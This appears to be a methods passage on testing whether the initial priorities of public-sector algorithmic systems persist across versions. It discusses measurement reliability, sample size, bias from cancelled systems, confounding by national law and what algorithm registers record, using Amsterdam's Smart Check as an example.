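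The choice of measure can greatly affect the raw figures. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on the risk preferences of 579,114 people. They estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural tasks, such as choosing between lotteries. If the true carry-over were 0.9, the questions would show a correlation of about 0.55 and the tasks about 0.23.

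Reliability is easier to measure in software than in people. Someone who takes a test twice may remember the answers or may have changed in between, but a frozen model stays the same. Researchers can run each model on two separate batches and estimate reliability directly from the correlation between the two sets of results across all the systems. If one batch gives a reliability of 0.7, the average of four gives about 0.9. This works only for built-in priorities, because researchers can't rerun the decisions of the officials who used the system in 2015.

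### How many systems it would take

*On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability* notes that correlations need large samples, and weaker ones even larger. The three-version method divides one correlation by another, which makes the result noisier still. With a reliability of 0.7 and a true carry-over of 0.9, the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of systems. For 100 systems it is 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.1. That interval includes both 0.7, at which half of any difference would be gone within two versions, and 1, at which nothing would ever fade, so a study of 100 systems would do little to settle whether first priorities persist.

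Very small samples can produce impossible estimates. In one of Valera's examples, with 30 students, the estimate was 1.165, though the true value can't exceed 1.

The claim that half of a difference remains after three new versions requires a carry-over of at least 0.79 per version. If the true figure is 0.9, a study needs about 700 systems for an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 0.79. Testing each version on four batches instead of one cuts this to about 150, and running the extra batches is far easier than finding another 550 systems. But 150 is still a lot of systems with three runnable versions each, and systems from the same vendor aren't fully independent.

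### Systems that disappear

Cancelled systems drop out of the sample, and they probably differ from those that remain. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 cases in which public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused automated systems. In 31 cases the system was already in use, in nine it had reached a pilot and in three it was still in development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition.

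Doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, and official concerns about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination contributed to 13. These two reasons could skew a study's results in opposite directions. Suppose 30 systems have an implied weight of €100 on sparing needless checks and 30 have a weight of €20, for an average of €60. If operators cancel 20 of the €100 systems because they recover too little money, the average among the remaining systems falls to €40, although no system has changed its priorities. Cancelling the systems with the lowest weights because they are unfair would raise the average, also without any change in priorities.

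Order stability has a similar problem. In a hypothetical group of 100 systems that start out fairer than most, operators have cancelled 30 after three new versions, and 56 of the remaining 70 are still fairer than most. That is 80% of the remaining systems, but it could be anywhere from 56% to 86% of the original 100, depending on how many of the cancelled ones would have stayed fairer than most. The study should report that range. It should also count cancellations separately, since Amsterdam arguably kept to its priority by giving up its model.

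Even requiring three versions of each system biases the sample towards systems that lasted. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud ran from 2013 to 2015, and a system that short-lived may never have a third version. If researchers list systems at launch, they can at least count how many are excluded for this reason.

Redden and colleagues can't say what share of systems are cancelled, because nobody knows how many exist. They found cases by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents, and they warn that their list may be incomplete. Of the 31 systems cancelled after use, 17 had attracted critical or investigative press coverage, and 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge. A system that an agency switched off without publicity would be much harder to find.

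### Other things that look like persistence

National laws can keep systems' priorities different even when the differences that come from the systems themselves fade. Suppose 40% of the real variation in priorities comes from national laws that never change, and the other 60% comes from the systems, with a carry-over of 0.8 from one version to the next. The true correlation is then 0.88 between neighbouring versions (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) and 0.784 between versions two apart (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.64). Dividing the second by the first gives 0.89, which suggests that a difference takes about six versions to halve. The part that comes from the systems actually halves in about three.

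Comparing only systems under the same law would remove this error, and so would using a longer series. With a steady carry-over of 0.89 from each version to the next, the correlation after ten new versions should be about 0.32. In this example the correlation would be 0.46, because the part due to the laws does not shrink over time.

Shared data can mislead in the same way. If a national database records one group's income badly, every version that uses it may treat that group badly, even one that a new team builds from scratch. One test is to ask a team that has never seen the old system to build one from the same laws and data. If the new system's priorities are as close to the first version's as those of the operator's own third version are, inheritance explains very little of the similarity.

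The hardest problem in testing this claim is that operators choose their starting priorities. An agency with a strong oversight board may launch a fairer system and then defend that fairness through every update. The first and third versions will then be alike because of the board, and the agency might have ended up with a similar third version even if it had started with different priorities.

A study can get around this problem if the starting point is close to random. For example, a software vendor could randomly assign each new customer one of two equally defensible default cut-points, and researchers could count how many customers still have their assigned default three versions later. Few public bodies would agree to this for detention or welfare fraud, and they would be right to refuse unless both defaults were acceptable. Accidental differences, such as those between two contractors'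 versions of the same tool, would be weaker evidence but easier to find.

### What algorithm registers keep

A public register of algorithms seems a natural source for a sample. Redden and colleagues noted in 2022 that most governments didn't publish one, though cities including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York did. The researchers recommended that all levels of government contribute to registers and keep them up to date.

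The Dutch national register has an entry for Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page compares with the study's needs like this:

| The study needs | The entry gives |
|---|---|
| Start date | Nothing; the field is blank |
| End date and status | September 2023, out of use |
| A history of versions | Only the date of the page's last change, in September 2025 |
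| Inputs | 15 data points, described by type, such as assets and income |
| Target label | Only that the model learned from historical data |
| Results for each group | A statement in words, with no figures |

The entry's text is also out of date. It still describes Smart Check as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate. It describes the live pilot but not its results, which supported neither claim. A researcher who relied on the page would conclude that the system was fair and effective, and would not learn why it was stopped.

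One entry can't represent every register, but it suggests that registers could help researchers draw up a sample at launch and notice cancellations, because this one lists some systems still in development and keeps those no longer in use. It doesn't contain the measurements, so operators would still have to provide runnable versions and results by group. Researchers would also have to save a copy of each page every few months to build the history that the register doesn't show.

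### Results that would settle the question

Researchers should decide which conclusion each result would support before they collect the data. In this table, the carry-over limit is 0.79, as above, and the decision margin for the average is one percentage point in the share of the main result that operators give up for fairness.

| 95% interval for the carry-over | 95% interval for the change in the average | Conclusion |
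|---|---|---|
| All above 0.79 | All within 1 point of zero | First priorities persist |
| All above 0.79 | All beyond 1 point | Differences between systems persist, but the systems have moved together |
| All below 0.79 | All within 1 point of zero | Individual systems change, and the changes cancel out |
| All below 0.79 | All beyond 1 point | First priorities don't persist in either sense |
| Includes 0.79 | Any | Undecided on order |
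| Any | Crosses the 1-point margin | Undecided on the average |

A result in the first row should count as undecided if it disappears when researchers compare only systems under the same law, or if accounting for the cancelled systems could reverse it. Unless the starting points were close to random, the result would show that first priorities last, but not that the first version is the reason.

The researchers should also fill in the table separately for target labels, constraints and cut-points. If labels carry over at 0.98 and cut-points at 0.6, a pooled figure of 0.79 would describe neither. An operator could use the separate figures to decide which part to check first.
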